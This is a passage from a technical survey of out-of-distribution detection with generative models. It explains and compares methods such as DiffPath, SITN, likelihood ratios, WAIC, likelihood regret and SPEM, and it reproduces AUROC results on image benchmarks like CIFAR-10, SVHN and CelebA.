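A diffusion model can turn an image into noise without any randomness. At each step t, the network estimates the noise ε in the current image x_t, and the image changes by an amount proportional to that estimate. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, describe the resulting path by two statistics. The rate of change is √(Σ‖ε(x_t, t)‖²), where the sum is over the steps. The curvature replaces ε in this formula with the change in ε from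 one step to the next. A KDE fitted to either statistic's values on in-distribution images turns that statistic into a score.

DiffPath does not need a model of the in-distribution data. One network trained on ImageNet can be used for many datasets, and each new dataset requires only new KDEs.

DiffPath's theoretical support is a formula that expresses the KL divergence between two sources as a weighted integral of the squared difference between their ε vectors along the paths. In the formula, each source has its own ε function, but DiffPath uses one network for both. Two ε vectors can also have the same length but different directions, and the rate of change would not reveal that difference.

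If the model is a Gaussian with mean a and variance 1 in every direction, the rate of change is exactly ‖x − a‖ times a constant, so it depends only on the log-likelihood. Fitting a KDE to the rate of change then gives a two-sided test of the log-likelihood.

The image results suggest that this is roughly true. On CIFAR-10 to SVHN, the likelihood bound of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.091. A two-sided test of that bound would have an AUROC of about 0.83, by the formula A² + (1 − A)². The rate of change, computed with the ImageNet model, gave 0.856. The curvature gave 0.965, so most of the new information seems to come from the curvature. Heng and colleagues also define a version with six statistics that covers both properties.

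The resizing method can matter more than the choice of statistic. CelebA images are larger than CIFAR-10 images, so an experiment has to shrink the former or enlarge the latter. Bomatter and colleagues point out that DiffPath's AUROC on CIFAR-10 to CelebA fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when Heng and colleagues shrank the CelebA images instead of enlarging the CIFAR-10 ones. Enlarging makes images blurry, and blur is easy to detect. The shrinking algorithm matters too. In Bergamin and colleagues' experiments, a Glow model's plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.531 on this pair when they averaged neighbouring pixels and 0.932 when they copied the nearest pixel.

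### Testing the noise itself

The annulus test uses only the length of a flow's noise vector. In 2020, Wang and colleagues proposed testing instead whether the transformed input is white noise, that is, a sequence of uncorrelated values. A 2022 paper combined a flow's error in reconstructing the input with a penalty for atypical noise.

Bomatter and colleagues returned to the noise vector in 2026 with a method called Signal in the Noise (SITN). It relies on the coordinates of Gaussian noise being independent and identically distributed. One vector with 3,072 coordinates is therefore equivalent to 3,072 draws from a one-dimensional normal distribution, which is enough for a classical goodness-of-fit test on a single image.

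The first part of SITN is the Anderson–Darling test. It sorts the D coordinates from the smallest, z₍₁₎, to the largest, z₍D₎, and computes

A = −D − (1/D) Σ (2i − 1) [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z. The statistic is large if the mean, the spread or the shape of the distribution is wrong. For true noise it averages 1. A vector with one coordinate of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else, which gets a perfect score on the annulus test, has a value of about 1,190.

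The Anderson–Darling test sorts the coordinates, so it can't detect patterns in their order. Rearranging a noise vector from smallest to largest, for example, wouldn't change A. SITN therefore also computes the power spectrum, which gives the strength of each frequency in the vector, and divides the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean. This ratio is about 1 for white noise, higher if some frequencies dominate, and 39 for a pure wave with 3,072 values.

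To combine the two statistics, Bomatter and colleagues replace each with its quantile among in-distribution validation images and use the larger quantile as the score. Either statistic can cause a false alarm, so if they are independent, a threshold of 0.95 flags 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of in-distribution images. A 5% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of about 0.975. If the threshold is set on validation data, the false-alarm rate is correct even when the flow fits badly, but a bad fit makes the detector miss more OOD images.

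Using the same flow-matching models as for the likelihood, typicality and DoSE results from 2026, they measured these AUROCs:

| Dataset pair | Log-likelihood | SITN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.105 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.496 | 0.671 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| SVHN to CelebA | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| CelebA to CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.910 |
| CelebA to SVHN | 0.179 | 0.986 |

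SITN does well whether the model is trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN or the reverse, without any correction for how simple an image is. For models trained on CIFAR-10, replacing the larger quantile with KDEs, as in DoSE, lowered the AUROC from 0.946 to 0.915 against SVHN and from 0.671 to 0.615 against CelebA. The quantile rule works only for statistics whose high values indicate out-of-distribution data, so it would not suit DoSE's statistics.

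A second experiment used altered CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD data. Over 19 kinds of alteration, SITN had an average AUROC of 0.85, against 0.59 for the likelihood. SITN was especially good at detecting JPEG compression (0.97, against 0.45) and added snow (0.96, against 0.69), and weakest on reduced contrast (0.60) and fog (0.64). The likelihood detected added Gaussian noise perfectly, while SITN scored 0.91. The Anderson–Darling test responded more to changes in brightness, and the spectrum responded more to motion blur and pixelation.

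Some of SITN's errors occur because the network does not turn large patches of plain background into proper noise, even in CIFAR-10 images. The patches remain visible in the noise vector, and the Anderson–Darling test flags them. In the CIFAR-10 to SVHN experiment, 18 images tied for the highest possible score, and some of them were CIFAR-10 photographs.

The theory also has a gap. A flow preserves probability, so a set of images the model would almost never generate maps to a set of noise vectors that almost never occur. Bomatter and colleagues infer from this that OOD images have atypical noise. But any sufficiently small set of vectors has almost no probability, even a tiny neighbourhood of a vector that passes every test. The two tests can also miss some visible patterns. For example, one could move all the values far from zero in a Gaussian noise vector into one half of it, leaving their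 signs in random order. The values would still be normally distributed and neighbouring values uncorrelated, so both tests would probably accept the vector. Whether real OOD images produce noise that fails the tests is an empirical question, and the results on the six pairs above are mostly favourable.

DiffPath seems to require the opposite, since its single network is supposed to turn images from any source into approximately Gaussian noise. Both claims can be true if the noise is only roughly Gaussian. Heng and colleagues note that features of the original image sometimes remain visible at the end of the path, and SITN detects traces of this kind.

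### Likelihoods inside a probabilistic circuit

Bhumika K and colleagues published a batch test in August 2026 that uses a vector L(x) of likelihoods from selected nodes of a probabilistic circuit. Each node covers some of the variables. The test averages L(x) over a batch of T inputs and measures the distance Δ between this average and its expected value under the circuit, μ. Inputs from an OOD source may have ordinary likelihoods overall but unusual likelihoods for some groups of variables. The entries of the average that deviate most from μ also show which variables have changed.

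For certain circuits, one can compute μ and the covariance matrix Σ of L(x) exactly. If the batch comes from the circuit's own distribution, Δ² averages tr(Σ)/T, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The test rejects the batch if

Δ² > [tr(Σ) + z √(2 tr(Σ²))] / T

with z = 1.64 for a 5% false-alarm rate.

The formula also suggests why this test raised so many false alarms on large batches of real data. The limit on Δ² shrinks in proportion to 1/T. But a circuit never fits the data perfectly, so Δ² can't fall below the squared distance between μ and the true average for real data. Suppose that squared distance is 0.002 and the limit is 2/T. The misfit is negligible for batches of 10, where the limit is 0.2, but equals the limit for batches of 1,000. As with the typicality test, a threshold from real validation data would correct this.

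The test also cannot distinguish two sources with the same average L(x), however much they differ otherwise. It applies only to discrete variables, where every likelihood lies between 0 and 1.

### What each method requires

Only the circuit test needs a batch of inputs, although batches also help the gradient methods considerably. Rao's test takes a lot of computation to set up because its matrix F requires a separate gradient for every training input. For flows, the local dimension requires the full matrix of derivatives, which is practical to compute for Glow but, according to Bomatter and colleagues, takes too much computation for flow-matching models.

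| Method | Type of model | Gradients or derivatives | Inputs per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao's test with typicality (Bergamin and colleagues) | Any with a differentiable log-likelihood or bound | With respect to the parameters | One or more |
| Layer-wise gradients (Dauncey and colleagues) | Any with a differentiable log-likelihood or bound | With respect to the parameters | One or more |
| Local dimension (Kamkari and colleagues) | Flow or diffusion model | For flows, of the image with respect to the noise | One |
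| DiffPath (Heng and colleagues) | Diffusion model, possibly trained on other data | None | One |
| SITN (Bomatter and colleagues) | Flow with independent Gaussian noise | None | One |
| Node likelihoods (Bhumika K and colleagues) | Probabilistic circuit over discrete variables | None | A batch |

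## Methods that correct the probability instead

The likelihood of an image depends partly on how predictable the image is, regardless of its source. Several methods try to correct for this by adjusting the score while keeping a one-sided rule. They usually compare the likelihood with a second quantity that also depends on the image's predictability.

### Why simple images score high

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the failure of plain likelihoods by applying the cross-entropy formula from the typicality test to any source r. For a model with density q, it becomes

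E_r[log q(x)] = −KL(r, q) − H(r)

The entropy H(r) depends only on the source, whereas the KL divergence also depends on the model. Entropy is low for simple data, so a simple OOD source can score higher than ordinary data even though the model fits it worse.

For example, suppose the model is a standard normal distribution that fits the ordinary data perfectly, and the OOD data have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1.

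| Source | KL divergence | Entropy | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1.419 | −1.419 |
| OOD | 1.808 | −0.884 | −0.924 |

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show that such a gap in the averages can also make OOD inputs score higher than ordinary ones in almost all individual pairs. With 3,072 independent dimensions like the one in the table, the gap is about 1,521, and the difference in log-likelihood between a random OOD input and a random ordinary one has a variance of 1,536. The OOD input therefore scores higher in at least 99.9% of pairs.

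The 2018 results for Glow allow a rough check on real images. No model can encode a source in fewer bits, on average, than its entropy. Glow trained on SVHN encodes SVHN images in 2.057 bits per dimension, so their entropy is at most that. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 uses 2.389 bits per dimension for the same images, so its KL divergence from SVHN is at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model therefore fits SVHN badly, though the likelihood alone doesn't show this.

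Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They also acknowledge that entropy may not fully explain the problem. If the two sources never produce the same image, a perfect model of one has an infinite KL divergence from the other, which no difference in entropy can offset. Real models don't behave this way, so imperfect fit may be part of the problem.

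### How a ratio cancels the entropy

Suppose a second model, the reference, has density b. The average log-likelihood ratio over the source r is

E_r[log q(x) − log b(x)] = KL(r, b) − KL(r, q)

The entropy H(r) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The detector flags inputs with low ratios, which the reference explains better. If q fits the ordinary source p well, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's condition for this to work on average is that KL(r, b) is not much larger than KL(p, b), meaning the reference should fit the OOD data about as well as the ordinary data, or better.

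Cancelling the entropy is not enough if the reference is unsuitable. In the example above, two possible references are normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations of 0.3 and 3, respectively.

| Standard deviation of the reference | Average ratio, ordinary data | Average ratio, OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.85 | −1.15 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 1.09 |

The narrow reference corrects the order because it makes the ratio lowest near zero, where the OOD data are. The wide reference makes the ratio lowest far from zero, so the order stays reversed.

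### A background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, began with the problem that a classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA will encounter species not yet discovered when it was trained. They trained a generative model on sequences of 250 letters from ten classes discovered before 2011 and tested it on classes discovered after 2016. The plain likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.626. They found that it depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies widely among bacteria and is a poor indicator of whether a class is new.

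Ren and colleagues treat an input as a background part and a semantic part, such as the black border of a picture and the garment in it. If the two parts are independent, the input's log-likelihood is the sum of theirs. Ren and colleagues train a second model of the same design on corrupted copies of the training data, in which they replace each letter or pixel value with a different random one at a fixed rate, usually 10% to 20%. The corruption destroys most of the semantic structure but leaves the background statistics, so both models should predict the background about equally well, and its contribution should cancel in the ratio of their likelihoods.

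Suppose a picture of a digit has 600 black pixels and 184 others, while a picture of a shirt has 400 and 384. A model trained on clothing gives each black pixel a probability of 0.95, each of the shirt's other pixels 0.1 and each of the digit's other pixels 0.02. The log-likelihood is then −751 for the digit and −905 for the shirt, so the digit scores higher. If the background model also gives black pixels 0.95 but gives all other pixels 0.02, the log ratio is 0 for the digit and 618 for the shirt. Ren and colleagues observed a similar pattern in real images, with ratios close to zero for digits and mostly positive for clothing.

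| Dataset pair | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Known to newly discovered bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The image models were versions of PixelCNN++. All three ratios use background models with an additional penalty on large weights.

The method requires training a second model and choosing the corruption rate. Ren and colleagues chose the rate using OOD data from a different source than the test data, such as NotMNIST letters for the FashionMNIST model and greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-10 model. They report that simulated OOD data can be used instead. With either real or simulated data, the designer has to guess what kind of OOD data to prepare for.

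### File size and general images as references

A general-purpose image compressor can replace the second model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, subtract the size of the compressed image, L(x), from the number of bits that the model needs:

S(x) = −log₂ q(x) − L(x)

A high score indicates OOD data. A compressor that stores an image in L(x) bits implicitly gives it a probability of about 2^(−L(x)), so S(x) is again a likelihood ratio, with its sign reversed. If a compressor needed 6 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 photographs and 4 for house numbers, Glow's 2018 figures would give scores of −2.5 and −1.6, so the house numbers would correctly score higher.

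The score requires compressing each image once and has no parameters to tune. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes an experiment that supports the reasoning. Repeatedly averaging neighbouring pixels in an image of random noise makes it simpler, and simpler inputs can get higher likelihoods. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends the approach to diffusion models, where complexity strongly affects the terms of the likelihood bound for low noise levels.

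*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses a model of general images as the reference. According to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, that model was trained on 80 million small images. Local features such as smooth areas and edges occur in almost all photographs, and they dominate the likelihoods of convolutional models. A general model should predict these features about as well as the specialized one does, so comparing the two should leave what is specific to the specialized model's training data. The method requires training a second model on a large collection of related data, although several detectors for natural images could share that model.

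### Disagreement within an ensemble

Choi and colleagues' method, mentioned earlier only for its annulus baseline, trains several models independently and combines their log-likelihoods into the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

WAIC(x) = mean of log q(x) − variance of log q(x)

The mean and variance are over the models. The models have all learned from the ordinary data and should assign it similar likelihoods, whereas their likelihoods for OOD data may depend on chance differences in training. The variance term lowers the score of inputs whose likelihoods differ between models. The method requires training and running every model in the ensemble, five in these experiments.

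Choi and colleagues reported that WAIC, using Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 1.00, against 0.075 for a single model. This puzzled them because, in a simulation with an ensemble of Gaussians, WAIC was highest at the centre and fell steadily with distance, so it should accept atypical inputs near the centre just as the likelihood does. They suggest that the SVHN images differed so much from the training data that the images' likelihoods varied strongly between models.

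Nalisnick and colleagues could not replicate the result. In their tests with five Glow models, the WAIC scores of the house numbers overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 photographs or were higher. They also tried the other group's optimizer and stopped training early as that group had, but neither made a difference. Ren and colleagues also got poor results with five models. Their AUROC was 0.221 for FashionMNIST to MNIST and 0.628 for the bacteria, where the plain likelihood got 0.626.

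WAIC also depends on the choice of units, because its variance term scales with the square of the unit while its mean term scales linearly. In the 2018 Glow, the log-probability gap between house numbers and photographs is about 2,290 natural-log units per image. If the models agreed perfectly on photographs, a standard deviation of 48 units (about 0.02 bits per dimension) on house numbers would cancel the gap. If the score were computed in bits per dimension, the standard deviation would have to exceed 1 bit per dimension. Two implementations that differ only in units could therefore reach opposite results, although there is no evidence that this explains the failed replication.

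Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that no score based on the level of these likelihoods is robust, so they use only the disagreement between models. They divide each model's likelihood for an input by the sum over all models to get weights w, then compute 1/Σw². With five models, the score is 5 if all the likelihoods are equal and close to 1 if one far exceeds the others. Low scores indicate OOD data. They report that this score significantly outperforms earlier methods on common benchmarks. However, it is very sensitive. If one model's log-likelihood exceeds the other four by just 5 natural-log units, the score is already about 1.05.

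### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, observe that many of these corrections fail on VAEs. Their alternative uses the VAE's encoder, which has learned to return good encodings for ordinary inputs but may return poor ones for others. For each new input, they optimize the encoding for that input alone while leaving the decoder fixed. The regret is

R(x) = L*(x) − L(x)

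where L(x) is the usual lower bound on the log-likelihood and L*(x) is the bound with the optimized encoding. Suppose the optimization raises the bound from −1,500 to −1,495 for a photograph and from −1,000 to −960 for a house number. The regrets are 5 and 40, so the house number looks more suspicious despite its higher likelihood.

The cancellation is more direct here than in the other ratios. Each bound equals log q(x) minus the KL divergence between the encoding and the ideal encoding under the decoder. Subtracting one bound from the other removes log q(x) for every input, leaving only the difference in the quality of the encodings. An OOD input that the encoder handles well will therefore pass the test, however improbable it is. Xiao and colleagues report the best overall results among the methods they compared on VAEs. The main drawback is that every input requires a separate optimization.

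### Adding noise before scoring

Kim and Yoon alter the images rather than the likelihood formula. If OOD images score too high because their entropy is too low, adding noise to them should lower their scores. They first added noise only to SVHN images and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. The AUROC approached 1 once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded about 0.01, or 2.6 of the 256 brightness levels.

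In use, nobody knows which images to treat this way. Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), therefore adds noise to every image in proportion to how unfamiliar it looks. A separate network, already trained on ImageNet, turns the new image and all training images into feature vectors. If λ is the new image's highest cosine similarity to any training image, the standard deviation of the noise is

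σ = α(1 − λ)

with α = 0.4 in the main experiments. An image with a similarity of 0.95 gets noise of 0.02, and one with a similarity of 0.7 gets 0.12. The detector then flags noisy images with low likelihoods. The flow needs no further training, but the method depends on the second network and a store of feature vectors for the training images.

The table gives AUROCs for ten dataset pairs with ResFlow, a flow built from residual networks. The last column uses λ as the score, without any likelihood.

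| Dataset pair | Likelihood | File size | Background ratio | SPEM | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.851 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 to SVHN | 0.028 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 0.936 | 0.953 |
| CelebA to SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.446 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.702 | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.972 | 0.921 | 0.945 |
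| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| SVHN to CelebA | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA to CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.183 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST to FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.087 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The two older corrections help on the three pairs where the likelihood is badly reversed, but both fail on MNIST to FashionMNIST, which the plain likelihood handles well. With Glow, they also hurt detection on SVHN to CIFAR-10, where the file-size correction lowers the AUROC from 0.992 to 0.527 and the background ratio lowers it to 0.108. Kim and Yoon used a fixed corruption rate of 20% for the background model, so tuning that rate might improve the ratio's results.

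SPEM does well on every pair, but similarity alone matches or beats it on nine of the ten. The noise may do little more than convert the similarity into a likelihood. A variant that gives the flow only the noise, without the image, did about as well as SPEM. In that variant the score can depend on the image only through λ, so the flow adds no information about the image. Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM outperforms similarity alone, and they take the variant's success as evidence that entropy affects the likelihood more than image content does.

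They also tested whether SPEM helps when the similarity is less reliable. For models trained on SVHN, they replaced λ with random numbers that separated the two sources with an AUROC of about 0.76. SPEM raised the AUROC to between 0.78 and 0.82. But ResFlow's plain likelihood already scores at least 0.995 on the same three pairs, so adding noise guided by a poor similarity measure made the detector much worse.

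### Specifying an alternative

A likelihood ratio compares an input's probability under two models, so the designer has to choose the second one, called the reference. If the reference is the true OOD distribution and the first model is perfect, the ratio is the best possible test. In practice the designer has to guess, and the reference represents corrupted training data in Ren and colleagues' method, easily compressed images in Serrà and colleagues', and images in general in Schirrmeister and colleagues'. Ratios also have the advantage of being unaffected by a change of coordinates.

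The typicality test assumes no knowledge of the OOD source, which Nalisnick and colleagues point out may be difficult to specify. In the one-dimensional example, a two-sided test on large enough batches detects OOD data with a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 3, while each of the two references suits only one of these cases.

However, the typicality test misses OOD sources whose average log-likelihood matches that of ordinary data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the test ignores the entropy of incoming data, so lower entropy can offset higher KL divergence. Under the standard normal model, a source with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6 has an entropy of 0.908 and a KL divergence of 0.511, which give it an average log-likelihood of −1.419, the same as ordinary data. A ratio with that source as the reference would detect it in large batches, but only a designer who expected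 such data would choose that reference.

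## How the methods compare on benchmark datasets

AUROCs from different papers are hard to compare because each group trains its own models. Morningstar and colleagues avoided this problem in 2020 by applying the likelihood, WAIC, the single-input typicality test, the likelihood ratio and both versions of DoSE to the same trained models. DoSE outperformed the other methods by a wide margin on several dataset pairs. Later papers that tested DoSE or a close relative on newly trained models found a much smaller lead over the typicality test, or none.

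### Hard pairs and controls

The comparison covers greyscale and colour images. VAEs trained on MNIST or FashionMNIST had to detect images from the other set and from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN or CelebA had to detect images from the other two sets, from CIFAR-100 and from ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

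Researchers call a dataset pair hard if earlier detectors, above all the plain likelihood, did badly on it. CIFAR-10 to SVHN is hard because the likelihood consistently ranks the images in the wrong order. Because the error is consistent, a two-sided test recovers most of the information. CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 is hard because the two sets are similar. For example, CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks that could be mistaken for CIFAR-10's trucks. The likelihoods of the two sets overlap almost completely, so a two-sided test doesn't help.

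Morningstar and colleagues also included two kinds of artificial OOD data, one of which was uniform or Gaussian random noise. Any usable detector should catch this noise, and all six methods scored 1.000 on it with the CIFAR-10 and SVHN models. But with the MNIST model, the likelihood ratio scored 0.277 on uniform noise and 0.228 on Gaussian, which means it usually ranked noise as more in-distribution than real digits.

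The other kind consists of test images from the training source, mirrored or turned upside down. With the CIFAR-10 and SVHN models, no method scored above 0.533 on these. For mirrored photographs, a score of 0.5 is arguably correct, since a mirrored photograph of a cat still looks ordinary. An upside-down photograph is more clearly unfamiliar, but flipping an image barely changes the local textures and edges that dominate a flow's likelihood.

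Flipped digits were easier to detect, with AUROCs from 0.760 to 0.861 for every method except the ratio. A perfect score is impossible here too. If mirrored 0s, 1s and 8s looked exactly like real ones and made up 30% of the images, even the best possible detector would reach only about 0.955.

### The 2020 results

Morningstar and colleagues trained five models on each dataset and evaluated every method on all of them. For the likelihood ratio, they also trained background models on images with 15% of the pixel values randomly replaced. The table gives AUROCs for seven of the pairs.

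| Dataset pair | Likelihood | WAIC | Typicality | Likelihood ratio | DoSE (KDE) | DoSE (SVM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.931 | 0.950 | 0.901 | 0.503 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.064 | 0.143 | 0.870 | 0.064 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.914 | 0.928 | 0.848 | 0.914 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 to ImageNet32 | 0.794 | 0.870 | 0.754 | 0.795 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
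| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.532 | 0.548 | 0.520 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.802 | 0.970 | 0.819 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| CelebA to CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.634 | 0.323 | 0.861 | 0.949 |

DoSE has the highest AUROC on every pair except SVHN to CIFAR-10, where the plain likelihood scores 0.002 higher. Its lead is largest on CelebA to CIFAR-10, where the two terms of Glow's likelihood shift in opposite directions. On CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, its AUROC is 0.571, which is too close to chance to be useful.

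Most of the typicality scores are as expected from making the likelihood test two-sided. The formula A² + (1 − A)² predicts 0.880 for CIFAR-10 to SVHN and 0.843 for CIFAR-10 to CelebA, and the measured values are 0.870 and 0.848. DoSE's advantage over typicality on these pairs must therefore come from its other statistics or its more flexible density estimate.

The paper also gives each method's average rank, where 1 is best. Both versions of DoSE have an average rank of 1.2, each ranked with the other left out. The likelihood follows with 2.2, then typicality with 2.7, WAIC with 3.06 and the likelihood ratio with 4.19. The plain likelihood therefore ranks ahead of the typicality test, although the paper describes typicality as more reliable.

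The contradiction arises because ranks don't reflect the size of a difference. In 28 comparisons using models trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the likelihood scores higher than typicality in 16, mostly by small margins, ties in ten and scores lower in two. In one of those two, it scores 0.064 against 0.870 for typicality. The controls also strongly affect the average rank, since noise and flipped images make up 20 of the 36 rows in the full table. For a designer who wants to avoid a disastrous failure, the lowest scores are more useful than the average rank.

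Morningstar and colleagues report that on the hard pairs, all five runs of DoSE with KDEs beat all five runs of every competitor, and they put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.003. If all orderings of ten scores were equally likely, it would be 1 in 252, or about 0.004. Either way, this significance test only rules out luck in training and can't show that DoSE would win on other datasets or with another type of model.

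### Weak baselines

FashionMNIST to MNIST is one of the two pairs that made the likelihood problem well known, but the plain likelihood already scored 0.931 on it with this VAE. Ren and colleagues measured 0.089 with PixelCNN++, and Kim and Yoon measured 0.880 with ResFlow. A pair's difficulty therefore depends on the model as well as the data. DoSE's 0.998 here doesn't show that it can correct a reversed likelihood, because this VAE's likelihood wasn't reversed.

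The likelihood ratio did much worse here than in its original paper. Ren and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.930 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN and 0.994 on FashionMNIST to MNIST, but here the method scored 0.064 and 0.503. DoSE's scores of 0.973 and 0.998 are higher than the original paper's by only 0.043 and 0.004, and the underlying models differ. On all eight kinds of OOD data for the CIFAR-10 model, the likelihood ratio's AUROC is within 0.001 of the plain likelihood's, so subtracting the background model's log-likelihood evidently left the ranking of the images almost unchanged.

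Morningstar and colleagues speculate that the ratio performed poorly because they applied it to models such as VAEs, which may not separate an image into background and content as autoregressive models do. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and Yoon applied the ratio to ResFlow, which isn't autoregressive either, and got 0.851 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN and 0.972 on FashionMNIST to MNIST. The three groups used different corruption rates, which may have affected the results, and the 2020 background models may have been poorly trained.

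WAIC's AUROC on CIFAR-10 to SVHN varies even more. Its inventors reported 1.00. The 2020 comparison gives 0.143 in its table and 0.06 in the text of the preprint. Bomatter and colleagues measured 0.332 with five flow-matching models and found that the variance between models was about the same for both datasets. Another paper, discussed below, reports 0.760. Because the reported values range from 0.06 to 1.00, WAIC is a poor baseline for judging DoSE.

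### Later reruns

At least three papers from 2026 include the typicality test and either DoSE or something close to it. Bomatter and colleagues ran DoSE with KDEs on flow-matching models. Kim and Yoon tested the same idea as DoSE with a different density estimator, a Gaussian mixture fitted to several statistics of ResFlow. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) reports results for DoSE, typicality and WAIC beside newer detectors based on diffusion models.

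Each cell in the next table gives two AUROCs, the first for typicality and the second for DoSE. For Kim and Yoon, the second is for the Gaussian mixture instead. The 2020 figures are for DoSE with KDEs.

| Dataset pair | Morningstar and colleagues | Kim and Yoon | Bomatter and colleagues | Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.870 / 0.973 | 0.887 / 0.892 | 0.790 / 0.802 | 0.714 / 0.752 |
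| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.848 / 0.976 | 0.363 / 0.405 | 0.421 / 0.432 | 0.469 / 0.456 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.970 / 0.988 | 0.994 / 0.993 | 0.954 / 0.984 | 0.957 / 0.911 |
| CelebA to CIFAR-10 | 0.634 / 0.861 | 0.608 / 0.685 | 0.688 / 0.717 | 0.676 / 0.630 |

The average lead over typicality on these four pairs is 0.12 in the original paper, but only 0.03 in Kim and Yoon's results and 0.02 in Bomatter and colleagues'. Typicality is ahead by 0.02 in the last column.

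Typicality and DoSE outperform the plain likelihood when the likelihood usually rates out-of-distribution images above in-distribution ones, and this part of the 2020 ranking has held up best. On CIFAR-10 to SVHN, the likelihood scored 0.026 with ResFlow and 0.105 with flow matching, while typicality and DoSE scored between 0.79 and 0.89. On CelebA to SVHN with flow matching, the likelihood scored 0.179, typicality 0.656 and DoSE 0.776. But on CelebA to CIFAR-10, DoSE scored 0.717, slightly below the likelihood's 0.728.

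The largest discrepancy is on CIFAR-10 to CelebA, where DoSE fell from 0.976 to less than 0.5. The plain likelihood also fell, from 0.914 with the 2020 Glow to 0.496 with flow matching, so the cause is probably the images or the models rather than DoSE itself. Resizing is a plausible cause, because the method used to shrink the faces strongly affected results on this pair in Bergamin and colleagues' experiments.

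The reruns may be unfair to DoSE because Bomatter and colleagues tested only the KDE version. In 2020 the SVM version did much better than the KDE version on CelebA to CIFAR-10, so it might have kept more of DoSE's lead.

DoSE detected altered CIFAR-10 photographs better than typicality in Bomatter and colleagues' tests, with an average AUROC of 0.78 against 0.69. It matched or beat typicality on all 19 kinds of alteration, and its advantage was largest on JPEG compression (0.65 against 0.44) and frost (0.91 against 0.71). Neither method could detect fog. SITN had a higher average than either, but DoSE beat it on seven alterations, including blur, reduced contrast and three kinds of noise. These results support the 2020 ranking more clearly than the tests with whole datasets do.

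A detector with a good AUROC can still give its highest anomaly scores to in-distribution images. In Bomatter and colleagues' experiment with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, both DoSE and the typicality test gave their highest scores to CIFAR-10 photographs, including some of those with the highest likelihoods. Only SITN had SVHN house numbers among its highest-scoring images. With a very strict threshold, DoSE would therefore raise mostly false alarms on these datasets, even though it scores the SVHN image higher in about 80% of random pairs of one image from each dataset.

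### Against detectors based on diffusion models

Javid and colleagues compare methods on all 12 pairs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. Their own detector, DUO, adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it. It combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly one of the model's intermediate layers responds to tiny changes in the noisy image.

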